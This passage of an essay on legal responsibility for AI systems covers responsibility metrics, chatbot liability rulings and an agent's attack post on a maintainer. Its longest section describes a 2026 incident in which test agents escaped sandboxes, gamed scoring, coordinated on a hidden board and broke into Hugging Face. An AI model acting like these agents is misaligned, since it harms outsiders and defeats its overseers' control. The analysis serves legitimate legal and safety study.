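Douer and Meyer can fairly answer that they set out to measure contribution rather than quality. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for single decisions, such as the refusal of OQ's loan, where there is no series of cases from which to calculate an entropy. The first compares the person's final estimate with the estimates that the machine's information and the person's own information would each support alone. Suppose the score alone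 indicates a 30 per cent risk of default, the clerk's own reading of the file indicates 10 per cent, and she settles on 15 per cent after considering both. Her final estimate is closer to her own reading than to the score, so her share of the information is about 0.7 on this measure.

Their second measure concerns how reasonable the action was. It compares the expected value of what the person did, U, with that of the best available option, U*, given what the person knew:

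reasonableness = e^U ÷ e^U*.

The best option scores 1, and worse options score less. If approving a loan has an expected value of 2 and refusing it has 1, a refusal scores e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The score would separate the clerk who reads files from the one who rolls dice, because many of the random departures would score badly. But the result depends on the units. If we express the same values as 20 and 10, the refusal scores about 0.00005. Anyone who uses the measure in a dispute has to defend the scale as well as the values.

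A low human share does not excuse anyone either. One clerk may have contributed nothing because the bank gave her no time or information, and blaming her would be unfair. Another may have contributed nothing because she watched television all day. The formula gives both clerks a share of 0, but the second was negligent because she could have contributed and didn't.

### Votes and necessary links

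Computer scientists have proposed another measure, which does not depend on how predictable a person is. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the but-for test and ask how far an act was from passing it. If k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on the act, then

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1).

An act that was not a cause at all has degree 0.

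They illustrate this with an election among eleven voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have had to switch sides before one more could reverse the result, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. In a 1,001–0 victory, each voter would have degree 1/501.

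In a simple causal chain, each event happens only if the previous one does, and the last event is the harm. If any link had not happened, none of the later links would have happened either, including the harm. Nothing else had to be different, so k is 0 and the link has degree 1 ÷ (0 + 1) = 1. This is true of every link, however long the chain is. Splitting one link into two does not change the degree of any other, so nobody needs to settle what counts as a step.

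Suppose SCHUFA's low score led the lender's software to recommend refusal, and a clerk then confirmed it. If a higher score, a different recommendation or a refusal to sign would each have got OQ her loan, then SCHUFA's calculation, the recommendation and the signature each have a degree of 1. These degrees add up to 3, so they are not shares of a whole. A clerk who signs everything has a degree of 1 because she could have changed this decision, but a share of 0 on Douer and Meyer's measure because she did not make the decisions any less predictable.

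Redundancy lowers the degree of responsibility. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a low score from any of three agencies, and an applicant has low scores from all three. One agency's score would become decisive only if the other two changed, so each agency has degree 1/3. The agencies are no further from the refusal than SCHUFA was, and each has made the same mistake. It seems wrong for an agency to be less responsible because two others were equally careless, and Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American courts often reject that result. Under a standard principle of tort law, one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury.

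They concede that "degree of criticality" might be a better name for what they measure. A voter in a 100–99 election has the same degree as the only voter in a 1–0 election, although the first can fairly say that many others helped. In another example, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100 pounds. The porch can hold only 999 pounds, so it collapses. Most people would blame the first person more. The paper gives each a degree of 1/2, but by its own definition each should have degree 1, because the porch would have survived without either pile.

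Douer and Meyer object to a measure with the same formula because it applies to a known set of past actions and ignores probability. An engineer designing a system cannot yet know who will do what. This limitation matters less to someone investigating one refused loan. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) later refined the underlying definition of cause to account for what is normal, which brings it closer to how Hart and Honoré thought people pick out causes.

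Chockler and Halpern account for probability with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given what she believed before acting. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle is loaded but not which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

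On this account, causal distance can affect blame only by making harm less likely. Suppose an engineer knows that her act can lead to harm only through ten necessary steps, each with a probability of 0.9. If the harm happens, her degree of responsibility is 1, but her degree of blame is about 0.35, the chance of harm when she acted.

The degree of blame also depends on whether we judge a person by what she believed or by what she should have believed. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure. Judged by what he believed, he has degree of blame 0. A lawyer would argue that he should have read the medical literature and checked the patient's blood pressure, in which case his degree of blame is high. The clerk who signs without opening the file is in the same position. She may believe the score is right, but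 if proof that it was wrong was on the file's second page, a court could reasonably judge her by what she would have known after reading it.

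## False statements by chatbots and agents: whose words they are

When a chatbot answers a customer directly, no employee reads the answer first, so a court can't examine an employee's conduct as it could if a bank clerk had wrongly refused a loan. A Canadian tribunal and a German court have handled false chatbot answers without tracing them to anyone's act. Both treated the output as the company's own statement, much as if the company had printed it in a brochure.

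### A refund the airline did not offer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot's reply, customers who had already travelled could still claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for a refund of the difference within a week. An airline representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link, and the airline did not pay.

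In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's false information as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Taken literally, that argument would also have excused the airline for what its human staff said. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". He answered that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

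Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars for the difference in fares, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The fares, charges and taxes Rivers listed give a difference of $670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt $20.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers did not know whether it used a language model or a fixed script, or whether a contractor had built it. He did not need to know this, or who had trained the software, or whether anyone could have predicted the reply, because the words were the airline's.

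Moffatt still had to show that relying on the reply led to the loss, and Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. So the tribunal examined the causal steps from the chatbot's words to the lost money, but not those from the airline's staff to the words. The reliance also had to be reasonable, so a customer who pressured a chatbot into promising free flights for life would presumably lose on that point.

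Rivers also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but his reasoning is thin. He noted that the airline could not explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. This shows that Moffatt was careful, but it doesn't show that the airline was careless. In effect, Rivers inferred carelessness mostly from the false statement itself, even though a company could test a chatbot on thousands of questions and still miss one wrong answer.

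The decision carries little formal weight because, as Business Law Today points out, it does not come from a court. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) thought the decision analysed the problem "only rather superficially". Moffatt had no lawyer and an employee represented the airline, which may be why nobody pressed the harder questions. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Someone at the company has usually chosen every reply that a pre-programmed tool can give, which is not true of a language model.

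### A publisher described as a scam

A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), went further in a judgment of 28 May. The claimants were a publishing house and its subsidiary. In January, someone had searched Google for the name of their online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. An AI Overview, Google's machine-written summary, appeared above the results and began with "Yes". According to the summary, the business was known for dubious practices, lured people into subscriptions and often changed its name to be harder to identify. The article it cited was a law firm's warning about other companies and did not mention the publishers.

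The publishers' lawyers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not deal with complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, then asked for more information three weeks later. The summary had changed by the time of the judgment, and a newer version contained a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm. The court still granted an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, because nothing ensured that the old claims would not reappear.

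German law treats someone who makes a damaging statement more strictly than someone who helps spread another person's statement. A search engine that links to other people's pages normally has to act only after receiving notice of an obvious violation. Google asked for this lighter treatment, arguing that its summary merely presented information from other websites.

The court refused. The summary had its own wording and structure, including an opening "Yes" and a list of advice for victims, and it made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The judges also worried about a gap in protection, because the publishers could not sue the linked websites over claims those sites had never made, and under the lighter rule Google could have ignored any falsehood that was not obvious. The CJEU had reasoned similarly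 about SCHUFA, when it refused to let two companies escape a duty by dividing the work between them.

On this approach, a machine's independence makes the company behind it more responsible. A page that Google links to has a human author who can answer for it, but when software combines several pages into a new claim, there is no other author, so the claim is Google's. Matthias and Sparrow, by contrast, thought that a machine's independence could leave nobody to blame. The Munich court did not ask whether anyone at Google could have predicted the summary. An injunction of this kind does not require fault, so the court could order Google to stop making the statement without deciding whether any engineer deserves blame.

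### "Users can check"

Google's lawyers argued that sensible users see the links, know not to trust AI-generated information blindly, and can check it. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that a speaker can still be liable for a statement that further research could disprove. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper front pages, since many people read only the headline. The summary was complete in itself and contained no warning that it might be wrong. The judges added that if users really had to open every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

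Air Canada had made a similar argument about its link to the correct rule. Moffatt could have avoided the loss by opening that link, but the publishers could not have protected themselves by checking. They already knew the truth, and if they lost business, it was because other people might not check. A clear warning on every summary might therefore protect readers reasonably well but do little for those the summaries describe.

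There is some tension in the court's treatment of free speech. The judges held that the summary was Google's statement, but gave it little protection as an opinion because an algorithm had produced it and it expressed nobody's conviction. They regarded it mainly as part of Google's business. A critic could object that it is inconsistent to hold Google liable for the words as its own and then treat them as an algorithm's when Google defends them. One answer is that companies are also liable for many other statements that express nobody's convictions, such as price lists.

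*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, a commentary by Vetrugno (2026), calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. A higher court could reach the same result on narrower grounds. The Munich judges considered whether a duty to check might arise only after a complaint. They noted that this made no difference here, because the publishers had complained and Google had still not compared the summary with its sources. Google said it would appeal, as So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. Google says its summaries are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

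### Why the rule suits a company

Moffatt relied on the chatbot's promise of a refund because it appeared on Air Canada's website, and would have had no reason to trust the same promise from a stranger, who could not pay the refund. A company that puts its name on a chatbot benefits from customers' trust, and customers cannot see which contractor, model or employee produced a particular sentence. The company is also well placed to correct mistakes and to recover money from a contractor who supplied bad software.

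In *AI and Liability*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) compares AI systems with hired writers, whose mistakes a company would have to pay for. He argues that if the company did not have to pay for software's mistakes, it would have a reason to replace its staff with software. He also objects to a company honouring its chatbot's statements when it likes them and disowning the rest.

Schneier also cites tests in which about 10 per cent of Google's summaries contained mistakes, and calculates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries every second. That figure depends on every search producing a summary, but even a hundredth of that rate would mean nearly 14 million erroneous summaries a day. Most do no damage, but the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

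Google's side objected at the Munich hearing that liability for every damaging error could make a useful service too expensive to offer, but the court found that Google had provided nothing to support the claim.

### An agent with its own blog

Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, classifies AI agents by how dangerous they are and how clearly somebody owns them, and names the categories after dogs and their wild relatives. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), he calls Air Canada's chatbot a Pomeranian because it did little harm and had an obvious owner. His example of a fox, an agent that does little harm but has no owner, is one that attacked a programmer for rejecting its code.

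The programmer was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the library's code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people give an AI agent a personality and goals and leave it to work online. Shambaugh rejected the change. HIIG's *The AI agent that bit back* explains that the project had recently begun to require a human contact who could take responsibility for each contribution. The project had also reserved this task for beginners. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name, and later published an apology.

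The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month. Shambaugh reproduces much of the operator's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator called the project a "social experiment" and had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, run a blog about its work, and schedule nearly all its own tasks. The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

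The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported the hostile reaction, the operator told it only to "act more professional", and the agent kept running for six days after the attack appeared. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes an apology from the statement: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

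A file of instructions described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions and not to "stand down" if it was right. It also told the agent not to be "an asshole" or leak private information. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

Nobody has verified the operator's account. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person posing as an agent wrote it. He bases the first figure partly on 59 hours of unbroken activity and on posts that seemed too long and too quick for a human to have written. These are informed guesses, made without access to the agent's internal logs. If the operator did direct the attack, the case is simple, because a person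 who uses software to write a defamatory post has published it in the ordinary way.

### Whether the words were the operator's

If the statement is instead true, much of the reasoning in *Moffatt* does not apply. Shambaugh was not the operator's customer, and nobody trusted the post because of who was behind it, since readers did not know the operator existed. But defamation does not depend on such trust, so the author of a defamatory anonymous letter is also liable.

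The Munich court's reasons fit better. The post contained original claims in original wording, and no other human had written it. The operator had ordered the blog and could change the agent's instructions or switch it off. The main difference is that Google put its summary on its own page under its own name, while the agent posted as MJ Rathbun. It would be odd if giving the software a false name were enough to protect its operator.

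The case for attributing the post to the operator is stronger once the operator knew about it. Someone who learns that a site they control carries an attack on a named person, and leaves it there, has made a choice about those words. It is unclear exactly when the operator learned what the post contained, but the story had already spread widely for at least part of the six days.

An employer's vicarious liability for employees is another possible basis for holding someone responsible for an agent's false statements. It applies even to a careful employer who knew nothing about the wrong, but usually not when the employee was doing something unrelated to the job. Private people can be employers too, so running an agent as a hobby would not by itself excuse someone.

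| Basis for liability | What the victim would have to show | Difficulty in the MJ Rathbun case |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own statement | The words count as the operator's and are unlawful | The post appeared in the agent's name and the operator had not read it |
| An employer's liability | An employee committed a wrong in the course of the job | Software is not an employee, and perhaps cannot commit a legal wrong |
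| The operator's carelessness | A reasonable person would have foreseen such harm and taken more care | The instructions included a rule against behaving badly |

The attack was arguably part of the agent's job. The operator had told it to document its dealings with other programmers on the blog, so a post about a rejected contribution was a bad way of doing an assigned task. If a hired blogger had done the same, the employer would probably have to pay damages.

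The comparison is also weaker because an employer answers for a wrong that the employee committed, whereas software has no legal duties to breach. The victim can usually sue the employee as well, but software has no money to pay damages. Treating the words as the operator's own avoids the need to decide whether the agent did anything wrong. The operator's fault may still matter, because American defamation law requires at least carelessness about whether a damaging statement is true. Shambaugh would therefore have to show that it was careless to let software publish posts about real people that nobody had read, which does not seem hard.

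In a more conventional example, the technology news site Ars Technica ran an article about the incident with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. The site withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations, taking responsibility for them as it would have if a reporter had made them up.

### Finding the operator

Any of these routes requires a defendant. Air Canada could be identified because its name was on its website. MJ Rathbun's operator remains anonymous and had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Matplotlib's rule about a human contact was meant to prevent this problem, and the agent attacked Shambaugh after he enforced it. The Harvard Gazette reports a similar proposal from Weinstock, under which a bank's website, for example, could refuse any agent that doesn't carry its owner's identity,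 as a dog does on its collar.

Weinstock thinks that attempts to identify the person behind an agent may eventually fail. He describes "set it and forget it" agents that keep running after their task has ended, comparing them to stray dogs, and expects thousands of layers of agents that report only to one another. He is open to giving AI systems a legal status like a corporation's, so that victims could sue them. A bioethicist warns in Undark (2026) that this would invite "responsibility laundering", in which people blame the agent for what they set in motion. Air Canada's argument, as Rivers understood it, was an early attempt to do this.

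An owner who abandons or forgets an agent has a weak excuse for the harm it causes. Someone who abandons a dog is still responsible for releasing it, and the owner of a forgotten agent could have given it an expiry date. With thousands of layers, the problem is mostly proof, since a victim may be unable to show whose agent started the process. If surviving records identified one person, the number of layers would not make that person's decision to leave the agent running any more reasonable.

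Treating output as someone's own statement works only where the harm consists of words. If the agent had broken into Shambaugh's computer and deleted his files, there would have been no statement to attribute, and a court would have had to go back to causation, control and foreseeability. California, however, no longer lets defendants plead that an AI acted autonomously.

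## The 2026 Hugging Face attack: agents that chose their own means

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models and data. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was testing how well they could hack practice targets. Nobody had told them to attack another company. Whether OpenAI is responsible depends on what its staff did beforehand, what they should have expected and whether they could have stopped the attack.

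### What OpenAI asked for and what the agents did

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which accompanies a longer technical report, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They had to rely heavily on AI systems to read the enormous records, so many of their figures are estimates.

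The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to use it to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI wanted to measure the limits of its models' abilities, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and let some agents work for much longer than its customers' agents can.

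The test included 198 tasks that no model had solved, and some of these were impossible because the weakness they specified gave no way to break in. The agents rarely gave up, so many of them looked for ways to cheat. They used flaws in the software around them to get out of their sandboxes and onto the internet. They also found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal system. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned in these messages.

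OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR estimates that about 1,200 of them used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

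The agents had little to gain from the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing it. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the agents could have submitted the flag and passed. METR thinks they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, by looking at records of other people's ExploitGym runs.

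Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized", but added that the goal was a solution. METR found that agents joined anyway because they expected the group's research on cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part.

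KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, said, "The models were told to hack. They were not told to leave the building". In Carro and Lagnado's terms, people set the goal and the agents set the means. But each means then became a goal. To capture a flag, an agent had to satisfy the scoring program, which required knowing how the program worked, and to find that out, it tried to get into Hugging Face. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and took assignments from others. One agent, which had named itself after its task, issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that took them often passed parts of the work on. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to this one.

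A chain from an OpenAI employee to a command on Hugging Face's servers could therefore run through several agents, each acting on a request from the one before. The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg involved only one machine, Uber's self-driving car. If responsibility decreased with each added agent, OpenAI would have a much better excuse than Uber, and it could improve that excuse by letting its agents delegate more.

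### What people decided along the way

The attack lasted a few days, but OpenAI's staff had made relevant decisions for more than two months before it.

| Date in 2026 | What people did | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| May and June | OpenAI trained a research model to be persistent and to work with other agents | Left one another messages from 12 May |
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access | Reached the internet by 26 May |
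| 27 June | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop | Had gained administrator control of an internal system the day before |
| 4 to 6 July | Staff took that system offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses | Had overloaded the system until it failed |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests with safeguards reduced | Began new tasks |
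| 8 to 10 July | OpenAI launched more agents | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and found Hugging Face users' credentials |
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI launched more agents, and Hugging Face cut off their access on the 13th | Broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 to 21 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI stopped the tests after an alert on the 19th | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster on the 19th |

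OpenAI first trained the model with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Nobody had meant to teach the model to break into things, but OpenAI later found that this kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

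On 27 June, the on-call staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an internal system as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The July attack would probably not have occurred if the staff had stopped the test and OpenAI had not resumed it until it understood what was happening. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the response to the outage a week later did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance. Their repairs wiped the board, but only as a side effect. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

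OpenAI also tested later how much difference the missing safeguards had made. In preliminary experiments, its models were over 100 times less likely to break into outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Customers can also use a second model that reviews risky actions, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI examined. Running the test without these protections therefore looks like a but-for cause of the attack.

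OpenAI had a reason to remove some of them. Its filters would have blocked ExploitGym altogether, since the test consists of hacking, and a company has to see a model without filters to know how dangerous it could be. But a test without filters needs secure containment. The instructions are harder to excuse. OpenAI gave these agents shorter, more generic instructions than its customers' agents receive, and it could probably have told them firmly to stay inside the test without spoiling the measurement.

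Other people also contributed. Some Hugging Face users had left their credentials in a public dataset, and there were unnoticed flaws in both Hugging Face's software and the software that another company had supplied to OpenAI. All of these pass the but-for test. But they involved carelessness at most, and they came before OpenAI resumed the tests, so none is a later, deliberate act of the kind that breaks a causal chain on Hart and Honoré's view.

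After that, only the agents acted deliberately, in whatever sense they act deliberately. They are a harder case than the nurse's child who poisoned the baby, because some could explain what was wrong with the attack. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Writing that sentence and carrying on would make a human hacker more blameworthy, but in the agents' case it mostly confirms that a system can state a reason without being reliably guided by it.

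Blaming any one person at OpenAI is difficult. The on-call staff were the last people who considered stopping the earlier test, but they were responding to an unfamiliar alert in an environment that others had designed. If they took all the blame, they would be a moral crumple zone. The leaders had more authority but apparently knew less, much as the Patriot commanders knew less than Hawley did. Suing the company avoids the need to choose among these people.

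### California sues

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The suit names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). No court has tested its allegations.

The first of the state's two main claims is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, which roughly means that it unreasonably endangers the public, as a factory does if it leaks poison into a river. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, putting critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In a press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office objected that the public should not have to pay to protect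 itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

The other claim is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI deceived people about its safety measures and the attack. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes an allegation that the company "thwarted" the attorney general's investigation by withholding details of other incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI officials told the state that they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

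Both claims concern OpenAI's general conduct, so they depend less on the exact chain of events in July than a claim for the damage to Hugging Face would. A factory, for example, can be a nuisance before it makes anyone ill. The attack is still important evidence. The state alleges that it was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them with too little supervision, in an environment whose weaknesses the models could exploit. The state also alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-assisted cyberattacks for almost ten years, had evidence that its protections were too weak, and ignored obvious signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack.

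OpenAI's own documents support part of this by confirming the late-May sighting, the June alert and the decision to resume testing. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But it also attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. This explanation is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI had chosen to make the model persistent, some of its staff had seen the messages, and it could have learned from its own results that no model ever solved 198 of the tasks. Nobody seems to have put these three facts together.

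The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the allegedly risky ones and repay money that people and organisations lost. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Depending on what the court counts as a violation, a defendant would owe $200,000 for 80 incidents, which would hardly affect OpenAI, or $175 million for 70,000 messages and files. The orders about its practices and profits may therefore matter more than the penalties.

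OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. Its claim about other laboratories has some support. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of those cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

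That reply may help OpenAI argue that the suit is unfair, but it does not help much with foreseeability. If every major laboratory has seen agents get around restrictions, a reasonable laboratory should expect its own agents to do so.

### The defence that California has abolished

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred a company in OpenAI's position from arguing that the agents, and not the company, caused the harm.

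Clause (a) defines artificial intelligence broadly, as machine-based systems with varying degrees of autonomy that infer from their input how to produce outputs capable of affecting the physical or digital world. OpenAI's agents clearly meet this definition, but a spring gun does not, because a wire pulls its trigger without any inference.

Clause (b) applies when a plaintiff alleges harm by an AI that the defendant "developed, modified, or used". The defendant may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The clause treats developers, deployers and users alike, so a company that bought its AI from someone else cannot use this defence either.

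Clause (c) preserves every other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. It also lets the defendant present evidence of the comparative fault of other people or organisations. The table shows how the section would apply if Hugging Face sued OpenAI for the cost of the attack.

| What OpenAI might argue | May it do so? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agents attacked by their own choice, so OpenAI did not cause the harm | No | Clause (b) bars the defence |
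| The agents would have got in even with normal safeguards | Yes | This concerns causation |
| No reasonable company would have expected agents to organise an attack on a stranger | Yes | This concerns foreseeability |
| Hugging Face left flaws in its software, and its users published their credentials | Yes | This concerns the fault of others |

Clause (c) seems to address an objection from industry. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became section 1714.46, describes an earlier version that contained only the prohibition. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology lobby, accepted the bill's purpose but worried that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The final text protects evidence on all three issues.

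The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the defence, and cited Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as a failed attempt. One of the bill's supporters wrote that the bill would not make a victim's case easier to prove. One could reasonably ask what the law achieves if it bars a defence that had never worked and leaves the others available.

If a court came to regard AI agents as responsible for their actions, a defendant could argue that the agents' choices broke the chain of causation, as Bosque's choice to inject himself did in Kennedy's case. Clause (b) rules out that argument, however sophisticated the agents become. A company such as OpenAI could still describe how inventive its agents were to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

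How the section applies to California's own suit is less certain. Clause (b) refers to an AI that allegedly "caused a harm to the plaintiff", which fits Hugging Face better than a state suing over a danger to the public. OpenAI might dispute whether the clause applies, but a court that had to accept the law's purpose would probably be unreceptive to a defence that the agents alone were responsible.

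Some members of Congress want to intervene before an AI harms anyone. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. Neither ban is law. Under such a ban, a developer would be at fault for building a prohibited system, so nobody would have to trace the causal steps from the developer to a harm.

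### The kind of harm or the exact route

A defendant like OpenAI has the most room to argue about foreseeability, which section 1714.46 leaves open. The victim will say it was obvious that agents trained to hack might hack the wrong target. The company will say nobody could have predicted that hundreds of agents would find one another, misunderstand how a test was scored and break into Hugging Face to find out. Both describe the attack accurately, so a court has to decide whether the company needed to foresee that general kind of harm or this particular series of events.

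Some legal scholars have thought that AI's unpredictability might excuse its makers, and *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu 2026) reviews several of their arguments. Yavar Bathaee asked how a reasonable person could foresee what a system will do if even its builders cannot. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland went further, arguing that an AI's unforeseeable actions often break the causal link between a human mistake and the victim's injury. On that view, the AI's behaviour is a superseding cause, like the freak lightning that relights the fuse at the prison wall. This differs from saying that the AI is responsible for its choice, because lightning does not make choices.

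Abungu replies that developers chose the unpredictability. The argument relies on abstraction, which in engineering means describing a thing only by its inputs, its outputs and how the two are related. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, leaves out where the water and beans come from. The designer of an AI agent specifies a goal or a reward and leaves out how the agent will pursue it. Developers could have used simpler methods, such as short lists of rules that people can read, but they usually prefer large neural networks because these perform better. Abungu thinks that if developers gave up predictability for performance, they should not be able to use the unpredictability as an excuse.

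OpenAI's training of the research model is a fairly clear example. The company wanted its agents to be persistent and collaborative because those qualities make them more useful. Agents with those qualities kept looking for a way to succeed and found others to help them.

One objection is that large neural networks are opaque by nature, so developers did not really choose the opacity. Abungu answers that choosing a complex design is still a choice. That is right, but nobody knows how to build an agent that can do the same work from a short list of readable rules. The choice is often between an unpredictable agent and no agent, as Matthias described in 2004. Abungu also considers the objection that the whole industry builds AI this way, and replies that American courts have often found common practice careless.

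Choosing to take a risk also does not make every result of it foreseeable. Someone who buys a large, badly trained dog can expect it to bite a visitor, but not to press a switch and start a fire. Abungu's argument is a good reason not to treat unpredictability as an excuse in itself, but a court would still have to decide how precisely the developer had to foresee the harm.

### Three places where foreseeability matters

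In American negligence law, the victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was both a but-for and a proximate cause of the injury. Abungu explains that foreseeability can come up at three of these points, and the precision courts require varies among them.

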